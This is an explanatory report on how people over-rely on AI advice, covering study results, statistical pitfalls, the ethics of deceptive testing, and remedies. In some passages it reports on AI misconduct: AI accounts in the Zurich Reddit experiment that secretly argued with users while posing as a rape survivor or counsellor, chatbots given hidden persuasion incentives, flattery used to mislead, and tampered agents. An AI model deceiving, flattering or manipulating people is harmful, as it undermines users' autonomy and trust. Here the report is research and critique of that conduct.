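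Publishing the logs would expose people's private lives. A company could instead run an outside auditor's prompts on its logs and return only the totals, but the auditor would have to trust that the company had used a fair sample and reported every result. Researchers can also ask volunteers to share their chat histories, though people may hold back the conversations they most regret. A hospital can more easily study its own AI scribe if its contract gives it the drafts, the approved notes and the time doctors spent on each, because it can then look for patterns and check whether its remedies work without the developer's help.

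## How can testers tell which people and situations are most at risk?

A hospital that can test only some of its doctors must choose whom to test and under what conditions. Published experiments can guide that choice, but many of the traits studied make people more likely to follow an AI whether it is right or wrong. The doctors most prone to over-reliance may therefore be the least prone to under-reliance.

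### Personal traits

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) compared several factors in one experiment. The researchers gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. They showed a chatbot's answer beside each question and made half of the answers wrong. Participants could search the web or consult other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

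The table shows how each factor changed the odds that a participant chose the chatbot's answer. Doubling the odds would raise a 50% chance to 67%. The first four rows compare people one standard deviation apart.

| Factor | Odds of agreeing when the chatbot was wrong | Odds of agreeing when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Higher trust in chatbots | × 2.0 | × 1.7 |
| Greater familiarity with the topic (self-rated) | × 1.5 | × 1.4 |
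| Higher chatbot literacy | × 0.9 (not significant) | × 0.9 (not significant) |
| Stronger belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | × 0.15 | × 0.2 |
| Warm chatbot instead of a neutral one | × 2.1 | × 1.9 (p = 0.057) |

Trust and familiarity raised agreement with wrong answers and right ones by similar amounts. The researchers measured trust and familiarity after participants had seen the chatbot's answers, so a convincing answer may have made people more trusting or made a topic feel familiar.

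Chatbot literacy, meaning self-rated knowledge of AI and chatbots, was more useful. When the chatbot was wrong, people with higher literacy had 1.5 times the odds of finding the right answer, and they did not do significantly worse when it was right. But experience with AI does not simply protect people, because frequent users tended to have both higher literacy and higher trust, and higher trust lowered accuracy when the chatbot was wrong.

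The evidence on age is limited. Older participants had slightly lower chatbot literacy (a correlation of −0.20), but Yazan and colleagues left age out of their main models, so we can't tell from their results whether older people over-relied more.

Psychologists call a liking for effortful thinking "need for cognition". *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier studies in which people who scored high on need for cognition made better decisions with AI. One of these, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), studied designs that make people think before they accept advice. High scorers were also the best at resisting a chatbot's persuasion in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, although resistance helps only when the chatbot is wrong.

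However, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found no significant link between need for cognition and over-reliance. They measured need for cognition with only four questions, and they suggest that their game-like puzzles may have engaged everyone. Their figures are also inconsistent. They report a correlation of −0.31 with a p-value of 0.10, but a correlation that large in a group of about 138 people would have a p-value below 0.001. The strength of the link remains unclear.

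Findings on expertise conflict too. Swaroop and colleagues cite medical studies in which less experienced clinicians trusted AI more. Advanced programmers also caught more of a coding agent's hidden mistakes than beginners did. But the HAT-Lab researchers claimed, on weak evidence, that technical experts noticed tampering less often. Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as expertise, since someone can feel familiar with a topic or work in IT without being able to check the answer.

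### Time pressure, difficulty and stakes

Participants in the study by Swaroop and colleagues prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to the aliens' symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers counted giving the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was inferior or wrong as over-reliance. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without countdown timers on the screen.

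| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Average score when AI advice came first | 77% | 74% |
| Seconds per puzzle when AI advice came first | 76 | 41 |
| Over-reliance when AI advice came first | 41% | 59% |
| Over-reliance when people answered before seeing advice | 36% | 44% |

Time pressure raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points when the advice came first. But the advice also helped people in a hurry more, raising their average score by 23 points, compared with 11 for people without time pressure. Following the AI more often may have been a sensible response to time pressure, even though it meant accepting more bad advice.

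In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed shifts, and over-reliance rose only from 51% to 56%, an increase that could be due to chance. Participants kept working quickly after the timers disappeared, so the untimed shifts were a poor comparison. The paper also cites an experiment in which people who had less time to reconsider their own first answer usually relied on the AI less. Hurried people may stick with whichever answer they saw first.

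Task difficulty can mean how hard the work is for the user or how hard the tasks are on which the AI fails. Anthis and colleagues studied the second meaning with 577 US adults, recruited with quotas for age, gender and race. They expected people to lose more confidence in an AI that fails at something easy, because such failures make it seem unpredictable.

Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a chain of three boxes to larger diagrams with a fork or loop. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the prompts themselves and earning 50 cents for each success. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, a person who expects the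 tool to succeed half the time does best on average by bidding 25 cents.

| Failures seen | Average bid | Bid that would match the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Seeing more failures lowered bids, as the researchers had predicted. Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams made no clear difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a gap that could easily be chance. Easy failures also did not matter more when there were several of them. They lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more than hard failures did, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.036, one-sided).

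The last column of the table suggests that people undervalued the tool, especially when it was good. But they may have had good reason to expect more failures than they had seen, because success now depended on their own prompts. The bids also measure willingness to delegate, because nobody had to decide whether a finished diagram was right.

There is a little evidence that the timing of advice matters more when the work is hard for the user. Swaroop and colleagues looked at the more over-reliant half of their participants under time pressure. On hard puzzles, these people scored 55% if the advice came first and 70% if they had to answer before seeing it. On easy puzzles, the order made little difference. This was an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

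Researchers know least about how stakes affect reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues list stakes among the factors likely to influence it. In the film-question experiments, participants asked for advice somewhat less often when a wrong answer cost them 10 cents, but this is weak evidence about decisions that could kill a patient.

### Conversational style

For *Chat but Verify*, a 2026 Penn State study, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and received false information, for example that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The researchers randomly varied how conversational the assistant was and what it offered for checking its answer: nothing, a small warning icon, a button that people had to click to continue, or a button they could ignore.

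People found the false information more credible when it came from the more conversational assistant. Liao and Sundar explain that a conversational style weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and subjective judgement. A warning icon alone did not reduce trust. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that trust fell only among those who clicked a button, and that nearly half of participants checked when they had the option.

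People who chose to click may have been more sceptical to begin with. A fairer test would compare everyone who had to click with everyone who had no button, because those groups were assigned at random. Participants also rated credibility after a single exchange, so the study measured trust, not reliance. Because every answer was false, the study couldn't show whether a conversational style also makes people believe true answers. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a warm chatbot that added emojis and friendly phrases seems to have raised agreement with right and wrong answers about equally.

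In one experiment, Jones and colleagues measured how often people changed their minds when an AI disagreed with an answer they had confidently got right. When participants knew the AI had given correct advice four times before, it changed their minds 67% of the time through conversation and 25% of the time when the screen just displayed its answer. When they knew it had been wrong four times, the rates fell to 21% and 6%. Conversation made people easier to mislead, and finding out the right answers afterwards helped protect them from a bad adviser. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

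### Does a trust profile last?

A trust profile is useful only if it predicts what the same person will do on another task or another day. Within one session, people are fairly consistent. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, 82 of the 199 participants checked ordinary web pages on all six questions and 63 checked them on none. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

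Swaroop and colleagues found that over-reliance in the first half of a session predicted over-reliance in the second. If they split people evenly into high and low groups each time, their statistics imply that about two-thirds stayed in the same group, compared with half by chance. A hospital that chose doctors for extra checks this way would therefore misclassify about one in three, even on the same task within the same hour.

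A profile may be even less useful when conditions change. Among 41 people whose first shift had no timers, over-reliance in that shift did not predict over-reliance in the next three, two of which were timed. The sample is small, but the result gives testers reason to doubt that a doctor's behaviour on a quiet afternoon predicts their behaviour at the end of a night shift.

People also change over weeks. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real, partly with an AI's help. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average while they had help, but their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3% by the fourth week. The study measured skill rather than reliance, but someone whose judgement gets worse may start missing errors they used to catch, so testers would need to repeat a profile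 from time to time.

Other researchers sort people into types. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) had 130 people steer a marker on a screen while an unreliable detector warned them of threats in drone photographs. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 rounds, and software sorted them into three groups. Ninety-one "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust steadily as the detector succeeded or failed, 25 "disbelievers" trusted it very little, and 14 "oscillators" had wide swings in trust.

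The types differed in behaviour. Disbelievers followed the detector without checking in 18% of rounds, compared with 42% for Bayesian decision makers. The disbelievers' extra checking did not make them significantly better at detecting threats, and it lowered their score on the steering task, so they scored lower overall (963 against 1,082).

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) and *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) found the same three types in other groups of people. That suggests the types are not specific to one sample, but it doesn't show that a disbeliever on one task would also be one on the next. Finding out would require testing the same people on several tasks.

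Sorting people into types can also hide a lot of variation. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) grouped people by whether they would turn to an AI or a person for guidance in 30 scenarios. The group most inclined towards AI chose it only 32.8% of the time. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) sorted 382 students by questionnaire and classed 17 of them as "dependent". It had no type for students who refused to use AI on principle, and their scores made them look like mild "strategic" users.

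### The trap in looking for the worst group

Chung and Yang also tested whether 28 personality traits differed between their three types, and found seven significant differences at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce one or two, so some of the seven are probably real, but it is hard to know which. The smallest p-value was 0.008, so none would pass a strict correction for 28 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.0018 (0.05 ÷ 28). The best candidates are extraversion and high expectations of automation, which also separated disbelievers from oscillators in the 2022 study.

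They then used the seven traits to predict each person's type and were right 70% of the time. Calling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would also have been right 70% of the time (91 of 130), though it would have missed every disbeliever and oscillator. The researchers had also used all 130 people to choose the traits, so the people they set aside to test the prediction had already influenced it.

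False alarms become more likely as testers compare more groups. If they compare 40 independent groups of users at the 5% level and no true differences exist, they should expect two false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰).

The group with the worst result will also look worse than it is. If each of the 40 groups has 25 people, each person sees one planted error, and everyone has a 30% chance of missing it, the worst group will on average appear to miss about 50% by luck alone. Even if one group really is worse than the others, testers are most likely to identify it when bad luck has exaggerated the difference.

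The remedy is to search for a vulnerable group in one set of people and confirm it in another:

1. Divide the participants at random into two halves, keeping all of one person's results in the same half.
2. Search the first half as freely as you like.
3. Write down a single hypothesis, including the group, the kind of error, the comparison and the method of analysis.
4. Test it once, in the second half or in a new sample.
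5. Report the second result with its margin of uncertainty, and say how many groups you searched.

Splitting the data leaves each half with few people per group. In the example, 12 or 13 people from the suspect group would remain for the second test, but a tester needs about 124 in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 50%. Recruiting new people for that one comparison is usually better. It takes about 250 people, while giving all 40 groups 124 members would take nearly 5,000.

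Suppose that in the new sample 52 of 124 junior doctors on night shifts miss the error, compared with 37 of 124 other doctors. The difference is now 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from just above 0 to 24. The hospital has reason to act, but it shouldn't promise that protecting night-shift juniors will prevent many errors.

The diagram study illustrates the first half of this process. Anthis and colleagues found that people who rarely or never read or watched material about AI bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones, while other people did not. The result remained significant after the researchers corrected for the dozens of comparisons they had made. They found it by exploring the data and have not yet confirmed it, but it is a good hypothesis for a new experiment.

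The confirming test must also be one that a false finding could fail. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identified behaviour patterns associated with over-reliance, then checked them on held-out data. One criterion for a stable pattern was that over-reliance scores did not differ significantly between the two sets of data. A pattern seen in only a few people could easily meet that criterion, because small samples rarely produce significant differences. A stricter check would set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require the confidence interval for the difference to stay within that limit.

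### Spending more tests where failures appear

Testers who can run only a few hundred tests may want to use adaptive sampling, in which they begin with a few tests in each situation and then run more in those where people fail most. This finds weaknesses faster than spreading the tests evenly, but the overall failure rate no longer reflects how often people fail in ordinary use.

Suppose doctors miss 10% of errors during the day and 50% at the end of a night shift. If 90% of errors occur during the day, doctors miss 14% overall in ordinary work. A testing team runs 20 tests during the day and 20 at the end of a night shift, sees more failures at night, and runs its remaining 160 tests then.

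| | Tests | Errors missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| End of night shift | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| All tests | 200 | 92 | 46% |

The 46% mostly reflects where the team chose to test. To estimate the rate in ordinary work, the team has to weight each setting's rate by the share of errors that occur there, which gives 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%. That estimate is still imprecise because the team ran only 20 daytime tests, so the true daytime rate could plausibly be from 3% to 30%.

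Testers who use adaptive sampling can also abandon a dangerous setting too early. If doctors miss 20% of errors in some setting, ten tests there will show no misses about 11% of the time, and the testers may never return to it. They can reduce this risk by reserving some of their tests, perhaps a fifth, for settings chosen at random. Once the search ends, they still need to confirm the result for the worst setting with new participants and a number of tests fixed in advance.

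### Who is missing from the evidence

Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices as participants. Most of the experiments in this section also used students or paid online volunteers. Yazan and colleagues included people as old as 78, but someone that age who joins a paid research website and installs a browser extension is probably more confident with technology than many of their peers.

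Researchers also exclude some of the people they most need to study. Swaroop and colleagues excluded 119 of their 610 recruits for failing the practice questions. Yazan and colleagues dropped anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. Both rules make sense for removing volunteers who aren't trying, but a doctor who approves nine drafts unread at the end of a night shift behaves in much the same way. A hospital that applied such a rule to its own tests would discard its clearest cases of over-reliance. Testers could instead report results both with and without these people.

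Such experiments largely leave out children, because researchers need a parent's consent, and people in crisis, because taking part could seriously harm them. Simulated users and conversation logs only partly make up for their absence.

Working professionals are easier to study safely, but they are busy and expensive to recruit. The simulation of AI-drafted patient messages had 20 primary care doctors. If testers divided them evenly by seniority and by day or night shift, each group would have five doctors, and one doctor's mistake on a draft would change the group's miss rate for that draft by 20 percentage points. Several hospitals would have to run the same test with the same planted errors to find out which doctors were most at risk.

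## When is it acceptable to deceive people in order to test them?

To find out which doctors are most likely to miss errors, hospitals would have to give doctors false information and let them believe it is genuine. Warning the doctors about the errors would make them more careful than usual, but not telling them would mean experimenting on them without their consent.

Researchers who study misinformation have the same problem. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, quoted in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, point out that people may behave differently once they know that what they read might be misleading. They still think researchers should tell people they are in a study.

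### What research ethics allows

Psychologists' professional rules on deception, reproduced in Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials*, set five conditions:

- The study has significant scientific, educational or practical value.
- No effective method without deception is feasible.
- The researchers don't expect the study to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.
- They explain the deception as early as they can, and at the latest when they finish collecting data.
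- Participants can then withdraw their data.

US federal rules also allow an ethics board to alter or waive the usual consent requirements. According to NCI CIRB's *Determining Waiver of Consent Requirements*, the research must involve no more than minimal risk, be impracticable without the change, and not harm participants' rights or welfare. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), describes low risk as the sort people face in daily life. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) says researchers should not deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part.

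Planting an error meets the necessity condition only if the hospital wants to learn how often doctors miss errors they aren't expecting. Even then, the hospital needs to hide only which drafts contain errors and when they will appear. It doesn't need to hide who will see the results, and a doctor might refuse to take part if their manager would see them.

A test can also hurt people through what they learn about themselves. Oklahoma State University guidance calls this "inflicted insight". A doctor who discovers they approved a fatal dose may be badly shaken, even though the patient was fictional. It may help to tell them how many colleagues missed the same error.

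The rules let a hospital delay the full explanation until it has tested everyone, which stops doctors from warning each other. But the hospital should correct the false dose immediately, because a doctor who believed it might give it to the next patient.

Letting people withdraw their data can distort the results. Suppose 40 of 100 doctors miss a planted error, and 20 of those 40 withdraw after the debriefing. The miss rate among the remaining 80 doctors is 25%, not 40%. Testers have to accept the withdrawals, but they can report how many there were. Readers would then know that the rate for all 100 doctors was between 20% and 40%.

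### Agreeing to a test without knowing when it will come

People can consent to being deceived without knowing the details. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* describes US rules under which some studies can qualify for an exemption if participants agree in advance that researchers may mislead them about the study's purpose.

Recent studies of AI persuasion have used several kinds of partial consent. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) told participants that they might encounter persuasive information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people consented to the study but did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) gave the AI a hidden incentive and revealed it in a full debriefing at the end of the session.

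A warning can spoil a test if it prompts the behavior the researchers are measuring. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form said that information in the study might be inaccurate, and everyone assigned to hear arguments for a conspiracy received a correction before leaving. That is a sensible precaution, but in a test of whether doctors check AI-drafted notes, the same warning beside a note would remind them to check it.

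A hospital could weaken the reminder by asking doctors in January to agree that some drafts over the next six months will contain planted errors. At one drill every 20 working days, each doctor would receive about six, and would probably return to their usual habits between them. The hospital could check this by comparing the first month's miss rate with later ones. Careful doctors may also be more willing to agree in advance, so the results could overstate how well the whole staff catches errors.

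### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

People on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone whose view changes can award a "delta" to the person who changed it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to argue with these users. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas.

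For some comments, another model first inferred the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. Its instructions, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that users had given informed consent. The AI accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed a personal identity or experience.

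The researchers argued that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They said they had read every comment to make sure it was not harmful. They pointed out that people on this forum ask for arguments against their views. In its reply to the moderators' complaint, the university described the insights as important and the risks as minimal.

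In *META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team objected that people come to the forum to talk to other people and that its rules ban undisclosed AI. The moderators would have refused permission. They also complained that the researchers switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the ethics committee again. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University saw harm to the forum itself, because users may no longer trust that they are arguing with people (quoted in Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

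The moderators went too far when they wrote that the research showed nothing new. They noted that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, but that method can't show whether the person who posted an opinion would have changed it after talking to an AI. Still, the case that the deception was necessary is weak. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* shows that researchers can get people's consent to a study and then hide whether they are talking to an AI. This is somewhat less realistic, because people have come to take part in research rather than to discuss something on their minds. The invented biographies are even harder to defend, since more than half of the comments Jaidka and Ahmed analysed had none.

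The likelihood of a refusal did not make secrecy acceptable either. Under the University of Arizona's standard, that likelihood counts against the experiment, because it suggests that the researchers hid something that mattered to people's willingness to take part. Hurst compares the moderators to a school administration, whose permission researchers need before they study the pupils. She would also have wanted users to get an explanation and a chance to remove their data.

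Hurst thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, but admits that as a committee member she might not have foreseen it. Such problems are especially hard to foresee when a language model writes the material, because the committee approves a plan before the messages exist. The researchers' checks did not stop an AI account from describing its supposed experience of statutory rape. A committee could limit what the model may claim and have someone outside the team read a sample of the messages.

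The Zurich ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The university later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, and that responsibility lay with the researchers. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers eventually apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data.

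### Deception in a laboratory

The HAT-Lab study of tampered agents also depended on deception, but Li and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and recruited people who knew they were in a study.

| | Zurich experiment | HAT-Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Consent beforehand | None | To the study, but not to the tampering |
| Setting | A public forum with its own rules | Isolated workspaces with simulated tasks |
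| Personal information | Inferred from people's past posts | Basic details, linked to anonymous IDs |
| Explanation | To moderators after the study, and to users about six weeks later | To every participant after the study |

HAT-Lab is a much better model for tests of reliance. Its participants could leave at any time without penalty. But Li and colleagues do not report offering to delete participants' data after the debriefing. Such an offer matters because people can't decide whether they object to a deception until they know about it.

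The debriefing was also meant to correct misplaced trust in AI. Some participants who missed the tampering trusted AI more after the tasks than before, and without an explanation they would have left with that added trust because an attack on them had succeeded.

### When the tester is the employer

An employee can't refuse a test as freely as a volunteer can, because they may worry about their job. Drills that a hospital runs only to check its own safety may also fall outside the rules on research, in which case no ethics board would review the plans.

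In December 2020, the web-hosting company GoDaddy emailed employees an offer of a $650 holiday bonus and asked them to fill in their details. The Arizona news site Copper Courier reported that about 500 people fell for it. The company then told them they had failed a phishing test and would have to retake security training, but it later apologised.

Criminals do use fake bonus offers, so a company that avoids them may overestimate how well its staff would resist a real attack. But GoDaddy, unlike a criminal, really did decide whether its staff got a bonus, so they had good reason to hope the offer was real and to feel humiliated when it wasn't. The company could have used a less painful lure to test whether they checked the sender. Similarly, a hospital can plant a wrong dose in AI drafts to test whether doctors read them, and doesn't need to plant a false report that one of their patients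 has died.

Even a considerate drill can do harm. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious if someone might trick them at any moment. Staff may also trust the software less. A doctor who sees a strange dose and assumes it is another drill may delete the draft without reporting it, and the hospital will miss a warning about a real fault. The hospital could reduce this risk by replying quickly to every report and saying whether the error was planted.

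The safety gain has to outweigh these harms. Phishing research suggests that training people after they fail does little good, so the benefit of a drill depends mostly on what the hospital changes afterwards. If it does not intend to change the software, the screen layout or the workload, deceiving its staff would be hard to justify.

Deceptive tests are harder to justify when people are punished for failing them. A doctor's results over a year of drills depend partly on luck, and people who fear discipline have a reason to hide mistakes. Even the course that Hunter and colleagues suggest for doctors who keep failing could feel like a punishment, as GoDaddy's compulsory training may have.

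Employers can't obtain fully free consent, but they can get closer to it. A hospital could show the plan to staff representatives, who would have a similar role to the Reddit moderators, and let them veto it. It could then tell everyone that drills take place, what kinds of error they involve and who sees the results, while keeping the dates secret. If the representatives refuse, the hospital can still run announced exercises.

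### When live tests are too dangerous

Hunter and colleagues suggest keeping hospital drills away from emergencies by having managers choose the times or by letting some doctors suspend drills. Neither measure is enough for a system that helps diagnose emergency patients, because managers can't schedule around unexpected emergencies, and a doctor handling one may not have time to think about drills. Testers should therefore not plant errors in such systems.

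Training exercises can be more realistic without putting anyone in danger. For military operators who watch for threats, Hunter and colleagues propose long sessions in a separate training environment to reproduce the strain of staying alert.

A live test is also hard to justify when someone other than the person being tested bears the risk. If a department of 100 doctors ran five drills a day in total, it would run 1,200 in 240 working days. If the doctors missed 40% of the errors, the hospital would rely on its software to block 480 faulty emails a year. If the block failed once in every 200 times, two or three patients would receive wrong medical information that the hospital had planted. The doctors can accept the risk of embarrassment for themselves, but they can't consent to the risk to their patients on the patients' behalf. Addressing the drafts to fictitious patients avoids this problem.

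Hiding a correct AI warning to see whether doctors would spot a blood clot without it is as dangerous as showing them a wrong one. Testers can use past patients' scans instead, as Agarwal and colleagues did with chest X-rays.

### People in crisis

The psychologists' rules forbid deception that researchers expect to cause severe emotional distress. Testers therefore can't secretly alter a chatbot so that it confirms a psychotic patient's beliefs. A debriefing might make matters worse, because a patient who already believed that strangers were manipulating them would learn that researchers had done so. Under University of Pittsburgh guidance, an ethics board may consider a debriefing inappropriate if it would cause an unreasonable risk of harm. But if researchers can't safely explain a deception afterwards, they have a good reason not to attempt it.

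Simulated users avoid these harms, which is why SIM-VAIL used them, though nobody knows how closely they resemble patients. Companies that test only on simulated users or healthy volunteers create another ethical problem. People in crisis already use chatbots, so patients at home may be the first to discover a danger, with no researcher watching and no chance to give informed consent.

This is a strong argument for including people in crisis in research, but not for deceiving them. Researchers could ask people who have recovered whether the simulated conversations seem realistic. They could also observe consenting patients using an ordinary chatbot with a clinician present, or randomly give some of them a more cautious version. Someone with bipolar disorder might agree, while well, to let researchers study their conversations during a later manic episode, but an ethics board would have to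 decide what should happen if they objected during the episode.

Such studies would need close supervision. In the eight-week persuasion experiment, software alerted the researchers instantly to sensitive or unsafe exchanges so they could respond. A study of people in crisis would also need someone on duty who was qualified to help.

### The people who play the victims

Without simulated users, people have to play the distressing roles. Someone who plays a suicidal teenager has to write the teenager's messages and read replies that may encourage suicide. The workshop proposal *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) includes red-teamers' well-being among its aims but gives no measurements of the strain.

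The study of companion chatbots by Liao, Lim and colleagues included 960 conversations with simulated users in crisis. At half an hour each, a person would spend 480 hours, or 12 full-time weeks, playing someone who is thinking about suicide. A language model can play the role instead, but people still have to read some of the conversations to check the judge model's scores, and the most harmful ones are often the most important to check.

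Organisers can limit how long anyone acts out or reads such material, mix it with ordinary tasks and offer support afterwards. They should also let red-teamers turn down a role without losing pay, since a freelancer who needs the money may find it as hard to refuse as an employee does. A person who has been suicidal may write more convincing messages than anyone else on the team, but they should decide whether to use that experience.

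## What may be done with knowledge of who is vulnerable?

A hospital that learns its doctors miss most errors at the end of a night shift can change the software for everyone, for example by having the AI scribe compare allergies with the patient's record. It can add a check where the risk is highest, such as a second reader for notes approved after 5 a.m. It can train doctors to read drafts more carefully. Or it can treat some doctors differently, for instance by not letting those who failed several drills approve notes alone. Only this last option requires the hospital to identify individual doctors, and a year of drills can't do that reliably.

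### Which remedies work?

Raees and Papangelis sorted the interventions in the 22 studies they reviewed by their effect on appropriate reliance. Forcing people to reflect and offering a second opinion helped. Explanations that gave examples or highlighted influential features had no clear effect, nor did displays of the AI's uncertainty. The review counts results obtained under particular conditions, so it doesn't show how much each intervention would help a hospital.

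Cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that make people think before they accept advice, don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatry. The failure was clearest among people who scored low on need for cognition, who may need the help most.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forced reflection on longer work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-supplied plan and draft, and planted errors in three of them. Some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some did a what-if exercise about changing a step, some did both and some did neither. The researchers conclude that the assumptions exercise reduced over-reliance most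 effectively. It did significantly better than the what-if exercise, but not significantly better than no exercise. Their adjusted analysis links the assumptions exercise to less accurate feedback than no exercise, which contradicts their simpler comparison. Participants rated the what-if exercise as more helpful, although that group over-relied the most.

A second opinion helps most if it tends to be wrong in different cases from the first. Suppose two AI systems each make an error in 10 notes out of 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one note, and their disagreement will expose the first system's other nine errors. If they fail on the same ten notes, the doctor will see them agree on every error and be reassured.

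Explanations also help only under certain conditions. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. An AI scribe that linked each line of a note to the matching moment in the recording might meet that condition, but a paragraph defending the note probably would not. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites evidence that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources people can check reduce over-reliance on wrong ones.

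Showing people an AI's uncertainty can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each person saw either no uncertainty information, a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or highlighting on uncertain words. Highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often, and scores for each step made them check the web less. No display reliably improved accuracy.

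People may also disagree about what a confidence score means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, so she wouldn't need to. In the researchers' experiment with 5,151 people, labels for confidence and sources slightly changed how people judged an answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct.

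*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three remedies with 400 people: a disclaimer, highlighted uncertainty, and advice that left out the direct answer. The remedies reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. A test that used only planted errors would have missed this failure.

The evidence on training users is newer and more encouraging. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's views by about 48%, or roughly two points on a 100-point scale, and did not significantly lower their trust in AI generally. But the chatbot was always instructed to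 persuade, so the study does not show whether the warning would also make people resist a chatbot that was correcting a false belief.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), about 15 minutes of role-playing a language model being trained made people less susceptible to AI persuasion. Their self-rated AI literacy also rose, but that did not explain the effect. The earlier *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence that AI literacy protects people from manipulation, and reported that knowledgeable or frequent users are just as likely to be deceived. The new experiments weaken the first finding, though they tested people soon after the lesson. Phishing training gives reason to doubt that the benefit would last through months of routine work.

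### Should the system or the user carry the burden?

There is a case for having users check the AI's advice themselves. They know things the software doesn't, such as what a patient said after the recording stopped. They also keep the habit of checking when they move from one product to the next, and many people would rather learn to judge advice than have a company decide how much of it they can handle.

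However, training depends on attention, which a tired doctor or a distressed chatbot user lacks. A change to the system also helps people who never took the training, without anyone having to identify them. The company also controls many of the causes of over-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues point to human-like language, flattery and unwarranted certainty, and argue that education may bring diminishing returns while the design of systems encourages over-reliance.

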